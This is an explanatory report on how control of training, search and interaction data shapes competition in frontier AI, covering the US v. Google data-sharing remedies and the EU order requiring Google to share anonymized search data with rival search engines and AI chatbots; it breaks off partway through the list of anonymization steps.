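# Control of Data Access and Corporate Power over Frontier AI Development

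## What data frontier AI needs and who controls it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers build these models from very large amounts of data, and other organizations hold much of it. Google keeps records of what people search for and runs the video site YouTube. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and publishers own books and news archives. Competition authorities, publishers and AI developers disagree about whether a company that controls data, or access to users, can decide who builds frontier AI and on what terms. The answer depends partly on which data a developer needs, which changes from one stage of building a model to the next.

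### The stages of building a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it, correcting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after every error. A model needs many examples of a pattern before it can predict it reliably, so this stage requires a large volume of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. OpenAI collects other pages with its own crawler, a program that fetches them automatically, and gets some non-public archives through partnerships. Anthropic's *Public Summary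 of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists a similar mix and adds physical texts that the company acquired. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) includes publicly shared posts from the company's own platforms, Facebook and Instagram.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists three kinds of post-training data. Instruction-tuning data pairs requests with good answers. Human-preference data records which answers people preferred. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, for example, describes reviewers who judge several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The third kind is for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to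 repeat whatever scored well. This requires people who know the work and task environments, such as a software project with automatic tests that show whether the model's repair worked. OpenAI reports that it hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office tasks.

This stage requires less data, but the data can be harder to find elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), a background note from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the example of a hospital that alone holds the records a developer would need to adapt a model to hospital admissions.

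Developers also have existing models write training data, known as synthetic data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for this, along with specialised models, partly to fill gaps in languages and subjects where human material is scarce. In *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), the Brussels think tank Bruegel doubted the potential of synthetic data and warned that it might cause model "collapse", a sharp drop in the quality of a model's output. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta now all report using synthetic data, so the warning does not hold in general. But all four mix it with human data, so the warning may still hold where human data runs short.

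A trained model contains no information about events after its training data ends. For Gemini 3 Pro, that cut-off was January 2025, ten months before Google released the model in the EU. Grounding addresses this gap without retraining the model. When a user asks a question, software retrieves relevant documents, often through a search engine, and gives them to the model with the question. For this, a developer needs a search index (a database of crawled pages from which a search engine draws its results) or permission to use a publisher's recent material.

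Releasing a model to users produces data as well as consuming it. This interaction data includes what people ask, which answers they reject and how they rephrase a failed request. The OECD's 2024 note describes how a developer can use these records for fine-tuning, or show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback, and Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI features.

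Google's case is less clear, and matters more because Google holds so many search records. According to Axios' *What Google's AI knows about you* (2024), the company said it did not train its foundation models (its large general-purpose models) on search queries or Gmail inboxes, but typically did train them on Gemini conversations. Google's 2026 summary refers to data from users of "Google products and services" and gives Gemini chats as an example. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier assurance. If that assurance still holds, search logs help Google's AI mainly through grounding, by improving the search results the model receives.

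All of this relies on what developers disclose about themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designed the disclosure form to protect trade secrets as well as to inform (*General FAQ*). In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab evaluated 38 of the summaries and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The summaries are decent evidence of which kinds of data go into a model, but they provide almost no evidence of how much each kind contributes to its abilities.

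### Who holds the data, and whether a rival can get it

The table is a simplification, and individual holders differ.

| Data | Who holds it | Can a rival copy it? | Can a rival buy it? | Can a rival replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Website owners; Common Crawl keeps a free archive | Mostly, unless the site blocks crawlers | From some large sites | Partly, with other pages |
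| Licensed archives | Publishers and other rights holders | Not if the archive is private | Often, at a price | Partly |
| Platform content | Meta, Google and other platform owners | Often against the platform's rules | If the owner agrees | Partly, with public or licensed material |
| Search index | Search engine operators | No, but a rival can crawl the web itself | Sometimes, as a search service | Yes, at high cost |
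| Interaction data | Operators of search engines and chatbots | No | Rarely | By attracting users of its own |
| Expert work and task environments | Developers and their contractors | Rarely | Yes, by paying similar experts | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Any developer with a capable model | Where someone has published it | Yes, by paying to use a model | Yes |

Raw text is widely available in bulk. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) trained its open model Apertus 1.5 on 17 trillion tokens from public datasets, which puts it in the same top size band on the EU form as GPT-6 Astra. Kieran Maynard pointed out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that an earlier Apertus model and an open model with only three billion parameters also fall in that band. The band has no upper limit, so OpenAI may well have used several times as much text as Apertus 1.5 did. Still, a developer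 does not need a social network or a search engine to collect ten trillion tokens.

Of the types of data in the table, interaction data is the hardest for a newcomer to get, because a company normally needs existing users to collect it. The history of developers that started without a platform is direct evidence on whether this has kept any capable developer from the frontier.

Data is what economists call nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves no less for others. As Jones and Tonetti (2020) explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, many firms can use one person's location history or medical records at the same time. By contrast, a chip running at full capacity for one developer is unavailable to another. Jones and Tonetti argue that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. But a firm that holds data may hoard it for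 fear that a competitor will use it to build something better.

A data holder can withhold data in several ways. A website's owner can put pages behind a password or a paywall, or use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, which works only if the crawler's operator respects it. A platform can forbid AI training in its terms of service, and a copyright owner can sue. Some reasons for withholding data are good. Search logs and private messages, for example, can expose the people who wrote them. Jones and Tonetti propose giving consumers the property rights to their data, so that each person weighs privacy against the money from selling it to many buyers. In their economic model, this comes close to the best outcome. However, the model was not built around frontier AI, and it is hard to see how one person would bargain over a single sentence among ten trillion tokens.

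### When control becomes power over a market

A company can hold data that others want without having power over them. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most of its customers to rivals. For example, a cloud company would have it if it could double its prices and keep nearly all of its AI customers. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms out of a market. The OECD's 2024 note cites an estimate that the computing alone for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million, but economists dispute whether high cost by itself counts as a barrier.

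Foreclosure means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete, as a phone maker would if it blocked every AI assistant except its own. A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach data or users, such as the owner of the only app store on a phone. EU law uses the word more narrowly, for large platforms that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places fixed duties on them. According to Bruegel, the designated companies included Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple by July 2024.

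In a data feedback loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. For example, a chatbot's developer might train on the questions the chatbot got wrong and win back users who had given up on it. The loop weakens if extra data stops improving the product, or if a rival can get equally useful data by paying experts.

Economists have found some of these conditions in AI markets but not others. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected one producer or a small number to dominate the market for the most capable models. Training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the largest producer has the lowest average cost. Scarce data and talent also favour concentration. Later figures in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* suggest more competition. The number of language-model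 developers it tracks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight. The OECD still counts exclusive data deals and feedback loops among the risks it expects to grow.

### Refusal, terms and steering

A company can use its position in three ways, and they call for different responses.

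The simplest way to control data is to refuse rivals access to it. In December 2025 the European Commission announced an investigation of Google that dealt partly with YouTube. YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on its videos, while people who upload videos must let Google use them for purposes that include AI training. The Commission said these practices might breach competition law, but it had not yet proven that they did.

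A company can also supply the data but set the price or terms. OpenAI has signed a deal with the discussion site Reddit, one of several between large AI firms and content owners. Bruegel was concerned that smaller developers could not afford such licences. If they can't, a price offered to everyone can exclude them nearly as effectively as a refusal. Terms can also bind the people who supply data. According to the Commission, Google does not pay YouTube uploaders for their content and does not let them upload it without granting Google permission to use it.

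A company can steer AI development through investment or distribution without holding any training data. Bruegel described the usual deal, in which a start-up gets computing power and a route to customers, and a large technology company gets access to the start-up's latest models while often competing with them. The investor may influence which cloud the start-up rents or which products it builds. A company that controls phones or office software can choose which assistant users see first, and therefore which developer collects the interaction data. An order to share old search logs would do little for a chatbot that cannot reach those users.

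Governments have several tools for limiting this power. Once a court or authority has found a violation, antitrust remedies can require a company to share data, change its contracts or sell a business. Standing duties, such as those in the DMA, apply to large platforms without a finding that they broke competition law. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). By late September, Google had appealed against the data-sharing order (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

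Merger review lets authorities block an acquisition or attach conditions to it, but a company can sometimes get much of what it wants by hiring a start-up's staff instead, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. Copyright and licensing rules determine when a developer needs permission and whom it must pay. Bruegel wanted the EU to drop the rule that lets owners opt out of commercial AI training, arguing that licence fees hurt small developers most. Many owners would regard this change as taking their work without payment. Public datasets give every developer the same starting material, but they cannot easily supply private archives or the recent queries of millions of users.

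## United States v. Google: search data as the product of an unlawful monopoly

Google receives about nine times as many US searches as all its rivals combined. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had protected this position in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The act allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to keep one by shutting out competitors. A year later, in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies. Both sides have appealed.

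### How paid defaults fed the loop

Most people search from the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on a phone's home screen, which sends their searches to a default engine that somebody else chose. Users can change the default, but they rarely do, and many don't know they have one.

Google paid browser makers, phone manufacturers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which summarizes the trial findings, puts these payments at $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs. Google's first licence with Apple left Apple free to offer other search engines. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began sharing revenue with Apple in return for exclusivity. Apple asked for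 more freedom in 2009 and 2012, and Google replied that it would share revenue only if it stayed the exclusive default. By 2022 Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year, and the court found that these payments had helped keep Apple from launching its own search engine.

Google controls the Play Store, an Android app shop that phone manufacturers consider essential. Manufacturers could license it for free, but they had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preload its Chrome browser. Separate revenue-sharing deals barred Samsung, Motorola and the large US carriers from preinstalling rival search services. Altogether, about half of US searches went through access points covered by the exclusive deals. Another fifth went through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, which also default to Google.

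These deals fed a data feedback loop:

1. A default placement sends Google searches that it would not otherwise receive.
2. Each search leaves a record of what the person typed, which result they clicked, how long they stayed and whether they came back to try another.
3. Google uses these records to decide which sites to crawl, interpret misspelled queries, rank results and test new features.
4. Better results attract more users, and more searches let Google sell more ads.
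5. Google spends part of that revenue on the next round of default deals.

A competitor without default placements has fewer searches to learn from, so its results improve more slowly and it earns less money to bid for those placements. Google trained one ranking signal on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Google's share of US searches grew from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was nearly 95%. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6% of US searches.

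Google leads in the variety of its search queries as well as their volume. Mehta cited an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google, Bing or both over seven days. Google alone received 93% of them, Bing alone received 4.8%, and both received about 2%. The analysis counted each phrase once, however many times people searched for it. Some of this gap would exist between any large search engine and any small one, regardless of how the large one had grown. Still, a search engine cannot use people's responses to improve its results for an unusual query it never receives.

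People in the industry call the resulting difficulty the "80-20 problem". According to witnesses, a company with enough capital can build, in the short to medium term, an index that answers 80% of searches. The remaining 20% are rare, "long-tail" queries, such as a search for the manual of a discontinued sewing machine. To answer them, a search engine must have found obscure pages and be able to identify the useful ones, and interaction data helps with both.

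Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years of launching its engine. The court attributed the closure partly to Neeva's lack of good distribution. Because Neeva had a working product but too few ways to reach users, its failure is clearer evidence for the finding about defaults than for the importance of data.

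Mehta attributed Google's success to its engineers, its steady innovation and Microsoft's failure to keep up on mobile phones, as well as to the deals. Google argued that he should calculate how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal deals before making it give any up. He found no case that required this. It's hard to see how anyone could do the calculation, since nobody can observe which search engines people would have used if the defaults had been different for a decade. Instead, Mehta required stronger evidence of cause and effect for the more drastic remedies.

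### What Google must share

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) runs for six years from February 2026. It bans the exclusive deals and similar ones for Google's Gemini app. It also creates a Technical Committee of five experts to help the enforcers (the Justice Department and a large group of states) supervise Google.

To receive data, a company must become a qualified competitor. It has to meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search markets. It must also apply for recertification every year.

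Each qualified competitor gets one snapshot of information about the pages in Google's search index:

- an identifier for each page, with a note of which pages Google considers duplicates
- the web address that matches each identifier
- the time when Google first saw the address
- the time when Google last crawled it
- a spam score
- a flag for the type of device

Google must provide the snapshot at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it. The snapshot does not include the crawled pages themselves, so a competitor still has to build a crawler, fetch the pages, extract their contents and index them. The competitor gains a list of pages that Google considered worth keeping, which could save a lot of searching for obscure sites. The list will become outdated, but Mehta refused to order regular updates because he thought they would go beyond repairing the harm.

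Google must also share interaction data from US users. This includes the data behind Glue, which the court described as a "super query log". Glue records the text and language of each query, along with the user's location and device type, according to PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling*. Search Engine Roundtable reports that it also records what appeared on the results page, what the user clicked or hovered over and how long they stayed there.

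The other dataset trains RankEmbed, an AI model that helps Google find and rank pages. The model can recognize a relevant page even when the query lacks some of the expected words, which makes it particularly useful for long-tail queries. Google trains it on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on scores from people who rate the quality of results. Competitors will receive the query and click data, but not the human scores or the model. Google must share both datasets at least twice, because training data needs refreshing, and the court will decide the final number.

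Building an index takes years, and users may not return to a search engine that gives poor answers in the meantime. The judgment therefore requires Google to syndicate its results, which means supplying them to competitors to show to their own users. A licence lasts five years and covers ranked web results and the maps, images and other features that Google supplies to existing customers. In the first year, a competitor may use Google for up to 40% of its annual US queries. The cap then declines at a pace the court will set.

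The enforcers asked for ten years of syndication at no more than marginal cost. Brave, a small company that runs its own search index, objected that such a low price would attract firms that just put a new name on Google's results, and would undercut Brave's own sales of search results to other companies. Mehta agreed and chose ordinary commercial pricing, with terms no worse than those Google offers other customers. He set the cap at 40%, double the 20% in the 80-20 problem, because the evidence did not show exactly how rare a query must be to count as long-tail.

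Some of the terms may be awkward for AI companies. Syndication covers queries from human users in the United States but not "synthetic" queries, which the court described as made-up queries for testing and developing a search engine. The judgment does not say how this applies to a chatbot that turns a user's question into several searches of its own. Google can also forbid competitors from scraping or indexing the syndicated results. Competitors may use the interaction data only to serve users through a search engine, search text ads or an AI product that answers a broad range of questions, so a developer could not buy it for unrelated AI research.

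### What the judge refused

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) described the feedback loop as running from defaults to searches, data, quality and money, and proposed remedies for the different links. Judge Mehta accepted narrower versions of the data-sharing and syndication remedies but rejected much of the rest.

| Proposed remedy | Why the judge refused it |
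|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | The causal evidence was too weak for a forced sale, and Chrome relies so heavily on Google's systems that a sale would probably make it worse |
| Ban on payments for defaults | It risked harming phone makers, carriers, browser developers and consumers |
| Sharing the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things and the links between them | Google does not derive it directly from user data, so it was not a product of the violation |
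| Sharing ads data | The request was too broad, and the enforcers did not show how it would increase competition |
| Sharing user data that trains Gemini models | There was little evidence that Google used such data, or that it gave Google's AI products an advantage |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Courts should not redesign products, and similar screens in Europe had barely changed market shares |

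He also refused to give publishers more control over Google's use of their content, because that request had no connection to the default deals.

The payment ban was the closest decision. Mehta accepted that it could encourage competition, since distributors would have to look to other search engines for revenue. But he expected most of them to keep Google as the default because it was the best engine. Google would then receive much the same searches while saving tens of billions of dollars a year on payments to Apple alone. If distributors chose another engine, many users would switch back to Google and the distributors would earn less, which he thought could make phones more expensive and reduce investment in browsers.

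He was also more willing to allow payments in 2025 than he would have been a few years earlier. Venture capitalists had avoided search, but AI companies were now raising enough money to bid against Google. He said he might reconsider a ban if the other remedies did not restore competition.

### Why a search case covers AI companies

At the first trial, no witness said that AI chatbots posed a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, chatbots were a central issue. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google was adding AI to its own search engine, and its US search queries had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with some results.

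The judge included AI companies for two main reasons. Chatbots that draw on web search do some of the same work as search engines, so their developers could provide the competition that search had lacked. He also wanted to stop Google from using exclusive deals to dominate AI as it had dominated search. Google's own proposal restricted such deals for Gemini, which made it harder to argue that AI had no place in the case.

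The remedies are not open to every AI developer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) rejected the enforcers' first definition of an AI product because it would have covered countless products unrelated to search. Under the final definition, answering requests for information on a wide range of topics must be one of the product's main functions. The opinion names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that already compete in the search markets or intend to, and that should have no trouble recertifying each year.

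### Search data and Gemini

The court's findings are better evidence of how Google uses search data in AI than Google's public disclosures. Mehta found that Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on records of queries and clicks. The company considered doing so but concluded that the benefit was not worth the cost. This fits the assurance Google gave Axios in 2024.

It is less clear whether Google used interaction data in post-training. Its search team adapts Gemini models for use in search, but there was little evidence that it used interaction data to do so. The enforcers also did not show that such data made Google's AI products better than others. The Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks. Google estimated in March 2025 that Gemini received 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT.

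These findings are strong evidence that search logs were not decisive for training frontier models, at least up to 2025. Google had more of these logs than anyone else and every commercial reason to use them, but decided they were not worth the cost of pre-training on them. The findings do not rule out a later change in Google's methods, or a benefit in some specialized part of post-training.

Search data can still help an AI product through grounding. Google's FastSearch technology quickly produces a limited set of search results for language models. It relies mainly on RankEmbed, so users' past queries and clicks help determine which documents a model receives. The court ordered Google to share the interaction data behind RankEmbed but did not require it to syndicate FastSearch results, because they are less reliable than ordinary results and would not help rival search engines improve.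 Google sells FastSearch results as part of Vertex, its cloud service for grounding, and the enforcers had not asked the court to bar Google from denying competitors access to that service.

### How much the data could help a rival

Competitors testified that Google's interaction data would help them improve, particularly on long-tail queries. They knew their own products well, but they also stood to benefit from access to the data. Google's own behaviour is stronger evidence, since the company uses the data at every stage of search and has built important ranking systems on it.

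Mehta found that more data would improve small search engines at an increasing rate up to some point, after which returns would diminish. This suggests that the remedy could help a company with a new index more than Bing, which already has years of its own data.

RankEmbed makes it harder to judge how much the volume of data matters, because it gave Google a real improvement in quality after training on a "small fraction" of Google's traffic. Bing receives roughly one-fifteenth as many US searches as Google, so it would need nearly three years to match 70 days of Google's logs. If Google used only a tenth of those logs, Bing could collect the same number of records in about 15 weeks, but it would not have the same variety of queries, which may matter more than the number. The public opinion redacts the percentage Google actually used.

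A more direct test would give a search engine extra interaction data, measure how much its results improved, and then see whether people used it more, since better results do not guarantee more users. Europe has required choice screens on Android phones since 2020, and Google's share has changed little. Apple's witness said Apple would still choose Google because it was best for customers. Data sharing might eventually change that judgment, but a competitor would have to improve enough for Apple or users to notice.

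### Google's objections

After the ruling, Near Media's *Court Chickens Out, Bigger Pie, Bottom Ad, EU Blinks* quoted Google's objection that sharing search records could harm its users' privacy. Removing names does not fully solve this, because a search for a rare illness and a small town's name could identify one person. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore required the enforcers to choose privacy safeguards, in consultation with the Technical Committee, before Google shares any user data. Competitors may not sell the data or pass it on without permission. Google also won the yearly recertification requirement, after arguing that a company might obtain the data and then abandon its plans to compete.

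These privacy protections could make the remedy much less useful. A common way to protect users is to remove searches that only a few people have made, but these long-tail queries are the ones competitors most need. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search Query Data Sharing Remedy* notes that the US court acknowledged that the kind of anonymization associated with the EU's rules can remove the overwhelming majority of queries. The court appears to have accepted that possibility. The choice of privacy method may therefore matter more to competitors than how many times Google shares the data.

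The second objection is about free-riding. Kevin Murphy, Google's economic expert, argued that Google would have less reason to improve search if competitors could share in the results. The enforcers' expert, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger competitors would push Google to keep improving, and that they would still have to offer something different to win users. Mehta narrowed the order in response to Murphy's concern. Google does not have to reveal its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models, and competitors receive a limited number of disclosures instead of the continuing supply the enforcers wanted. Mehta also thought that advertising revenue and competition in AI would keep Google investing. That seems right for a limited release of raw records, but the argument would be weaker if Google had a permanent duty to share every improvement.

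Google also argued that AI products were outside the markets in the case and unconnected to its violation. The evidence for the first trial closed in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the old default deals could not have deprived ChatGPT of users in the period the evidence covered. This would be a strong objection if remedies were meant only to compensate the companies that suffered, but antitrust remedies also aim to reopen a market and prevent the same conduct from recurring. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on these forward-looking aims, which justify extending the remedy to AI companies that challenge search, but not giving AI developers a general right to use Google's data.

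### The enforcers' objections and the appeal

Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argued that the remedy ruling would not meaningfully address Google's payments to distributors, which were at the centre of the case. The ban on exclusivity and the one-year limit on default deals give distributors more freedom, but Google can still outbid everyone else. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states argue Google will use its illegal gains to buy future defaults.

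The U.S. Department of Justice argues on appeal that Judge Mehta made a legal error by considering possible harm to Apple, phone makers and others without first deciding whether competition could recover without a payment ban. Mehta had acknowledged that continued payments would encourage distributors to stay with Google and might weaken his other remedies. The department also warns that AI products offer a chance for competition that may not last if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits on defaults. It has not appealed the decision on Chrome.

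This criticism of the remedy's reach is persuasive, because shared data does not by itself bring a competitor users. But a ban on payments might not work quickly. If Apple kept Google as its default without being paid, Google would have the same searches and more money. The case for a ban depends on whether distributors would eventually support or build an alternative, which neither side can know in advance.

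Google's appeal could remove the remedies altogether. In its *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, Google asks the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). Google says that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department answers that even having the best product does not entitle a monopolist to keep rivals from competing through exclusive contracts.

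The appeals court will consider legal questions afresh, but it will overturn the trial judge's factual findings only for clear error and his choice of remedy only for abuse of discretion. Google may therefore be more likely to succeed in challenging the legal basis of the case than in changing the list of data it must share.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause on some of the remedies, as reported in Lauren Berg's *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay* (2026). PPC Land's *Google appeals DOJ search ruling asks to pause data sharing remedies* reports that the request covered data sharing and syndication. Even without a pause, the interaction data could take a long time to reach competitors, because Google has up to six months to implement the privacy safeguards after the enforcers have settled them. The two sides have also disagreed about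 how to carry out the judgment. Google told the trial court that the enforcers want measures beyond those the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on 3 February. Google and the department later asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear oral argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The department's final brief, dated 21 October, listed the argument as not yet scheduled.

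## The European order that Google share search data with AI chatbots

The EU has required Google to share search data since March 2024 without any finding that it broke the law, whereas in the United States Google must share such data because a court found that it did. The EU requirement comes from Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to every designated gatekeeper that runs a search engine. Google is the only one, according to *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a legal analysis of the rule. When the operator of a rival search engine asks, Google must provide data on what people typed, which results they saw, how those results ranked and which ones they clicked. It must offer the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and anonymize any personal data about the people who searched.

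The article does not define how anonymous or how fresh the data must be, or how much Google may charge. Google decided these questions itself for two years. In January 2026, after long talks had failed to produce a dataset that rivals wanted, the European Commission opened specification proceedings, which set out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It adopted its decision on search data on 16 July, together with a separate one on Android. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a specification decision is legally binding, but it does not judge whether the company has complied so far and cannot impose a fine. A finding of breach can lead to a fine, and PPC Land reports that a parallel case about a different DMA duty ended with Google being fined €890 million.

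### Google's first dataset

Google opened its European Search Dataset Licensing Program the day before the duty took effect. The program released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld a result's ranking and click figures for a given country and device type unless at least five signed-in users there had viewed the result that quarter.

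Google told the Commission that these tests removed 90–100% of unique queries and 30–40% of query volume. The figures differ because people repeat popular searches. A million searches for "weather" add a million to the volume but count as one unique query. According to PPC Land, a counterproposal on the Tech Policy Press website put the losses at more than 99% of unique queries and about 42% of volume.

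The scheme therefore left out most of the long-tail queries that competitors need. The remaining data came once a quarter and was 4.5 months old on average. It contained totals for each query instead of records of individual searches, and gave no location more precise than a country. Google also excluded AI chatbots. It charged between about €1.6 million and €9.9 million for a full quarter's data, depending on the buyer's revenue. Only one company took out a licence, and it bought just a sample.

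The Commission treated this lack of demand as evidence that the scheme did not work. Buyers might have been deterred by the price, the age of the data or the missing queries, and low demand alone does not show which. The share of deleted queries is more direct evidence against the anonymization method, because it is Google's own figure.

### Who qualifies and what they receive

Google argued that AI chatbots are virtual assistants rather than search engines, partly because, it said, people cannot use them to reach a particular website. The Commission disagreed. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and it does not specify the form of the answer. The Commission sees no difference between an ordinary search engine and the part of a chatbot that finds and ranks web pages.

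To qualify, a company must have at least 50,000 average monthly users of its search service in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, it must also have offered search there for two years or, if the company is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. Google wanted a higher minimum number of users, but the Commission refused because Article 6(11) covers "any" search engine.

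The order differs from Google's first scheme in most respects:

| | Google's scheme from 2024 | Order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Delivery | Quarterly, 4.5 months old on average | Daily, at least seven days old |
| Level of detail | Totals for each query | A record of each search |
| Location | Country | Region, if enough people searched there |
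| User behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, hovering, scrolling and viewing time |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Basis of the price | Buyer's revenue and size of the dataset | Google's extra costs |

For each search, a recipient sees the query as the user typed it, any correction or suggestion the user accepted, and the language, device type and approximate location. It also sees which results appeared, their positions on the page and what the user did next. For example, if a user opens the first result, returns after four seconds and then spends ten minutes on the third, the third was probably the better page. The records include where ads appeared and whether people clicked them, but not the web addresses the ads link to.

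The Commission requires Google to share the same user data that it collects to improve its own search engine, unless anonymization or technical limits prevent it. Google does not have to share its algorithms. The shared data covers AI Overviews and the first query of each session in AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. The Commission also concluded that people can reach Google Search through Gemini, but left the sharing of Gemini data to later talks. This is a large omission for AI developers, since a growing share of questions may go to Gemini rather than to the search page.

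Each recipient chooses how long to receive the data, up to five years from when its access begins. Google must keep offering the data to new applicants as long as its search engine remains designated, whereas the US judgment lasts six years. The Commission expects the seven-day delay and five-year limit to push recipients to develop their own search technology.

### How the price works

Google wanted to base the price on the data's value to the buyer, which is hard to establish because nobody else sells comparable data. PPC Land reports that Google's own estimates, made with several methods, ran as high as $20–25 billion. Google considered cost-based pricing a form of expropriation. Potential buyers replied that the data is a by-product of people using Google Search, and most favoured cost-based pricing.

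The Commission chose incremental cost as the basis for what Google may charge, meaning the expense Google would avoid by not sharing the data. This includes anonymizing and formatting the records, storing the shared copy and sending it to recipients. It excludes general overhead and past investment in the search engine. Google may add a reasonable return on the capital it uses for sharing, up to its average cost of raising money from lenders and shareholders.

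Each recipient pays a fixed fee and a yearly one. Suppose setting up the system costs €10 million and Google expects five recipients. Each recipient, including any that joins later, would pay €2 million towards the set-up. If running the system costs €4 million a year, four active recipients would each pay €1 million a year, plus whatever Google spends on serving them individually. If two left, the shared running cost would rise to €2 million a year for each of the others. The data could therefore become expensive if few companies use it, even though Google makes little profit.

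Google may charge more to a recipient that meets the financial thresholds for a gatekeeper, which are €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. The extra margin cannot exceed the profit margin of Google's search business. This exception could apply to the largest AI developers and Microsoft. Small and medium-sized companies never pay more than the cost and the capped return.

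### How the order anonymizes searches

In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' searches with a number in place of each name, and people could combine one user's searches about a surname, a local landscaper and a housing development to work out who she was. The Commission's method therefore aims to make it difficult to connect one person's searches to each other as well as to that person. Google must apply four steps every day:

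1. It removes account names, device identifiers, internet addresses and the exact time of each search, and puts the records in random order.
2. It deletes searches that contain rare terms or are unusually long. Software first looks for full names, street addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and treats each as one term. Every remaining word is a separate term. A term passes if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) included it in their queries over 13 months, and it then stays on an approved list for five years. If any term fails, Google deletes the search. It also deletes queries that are longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language.
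3. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same language, type of device and region. If there were fewer, it replaces the region with the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the search. It also replaces exact viewing times with broad ranges.
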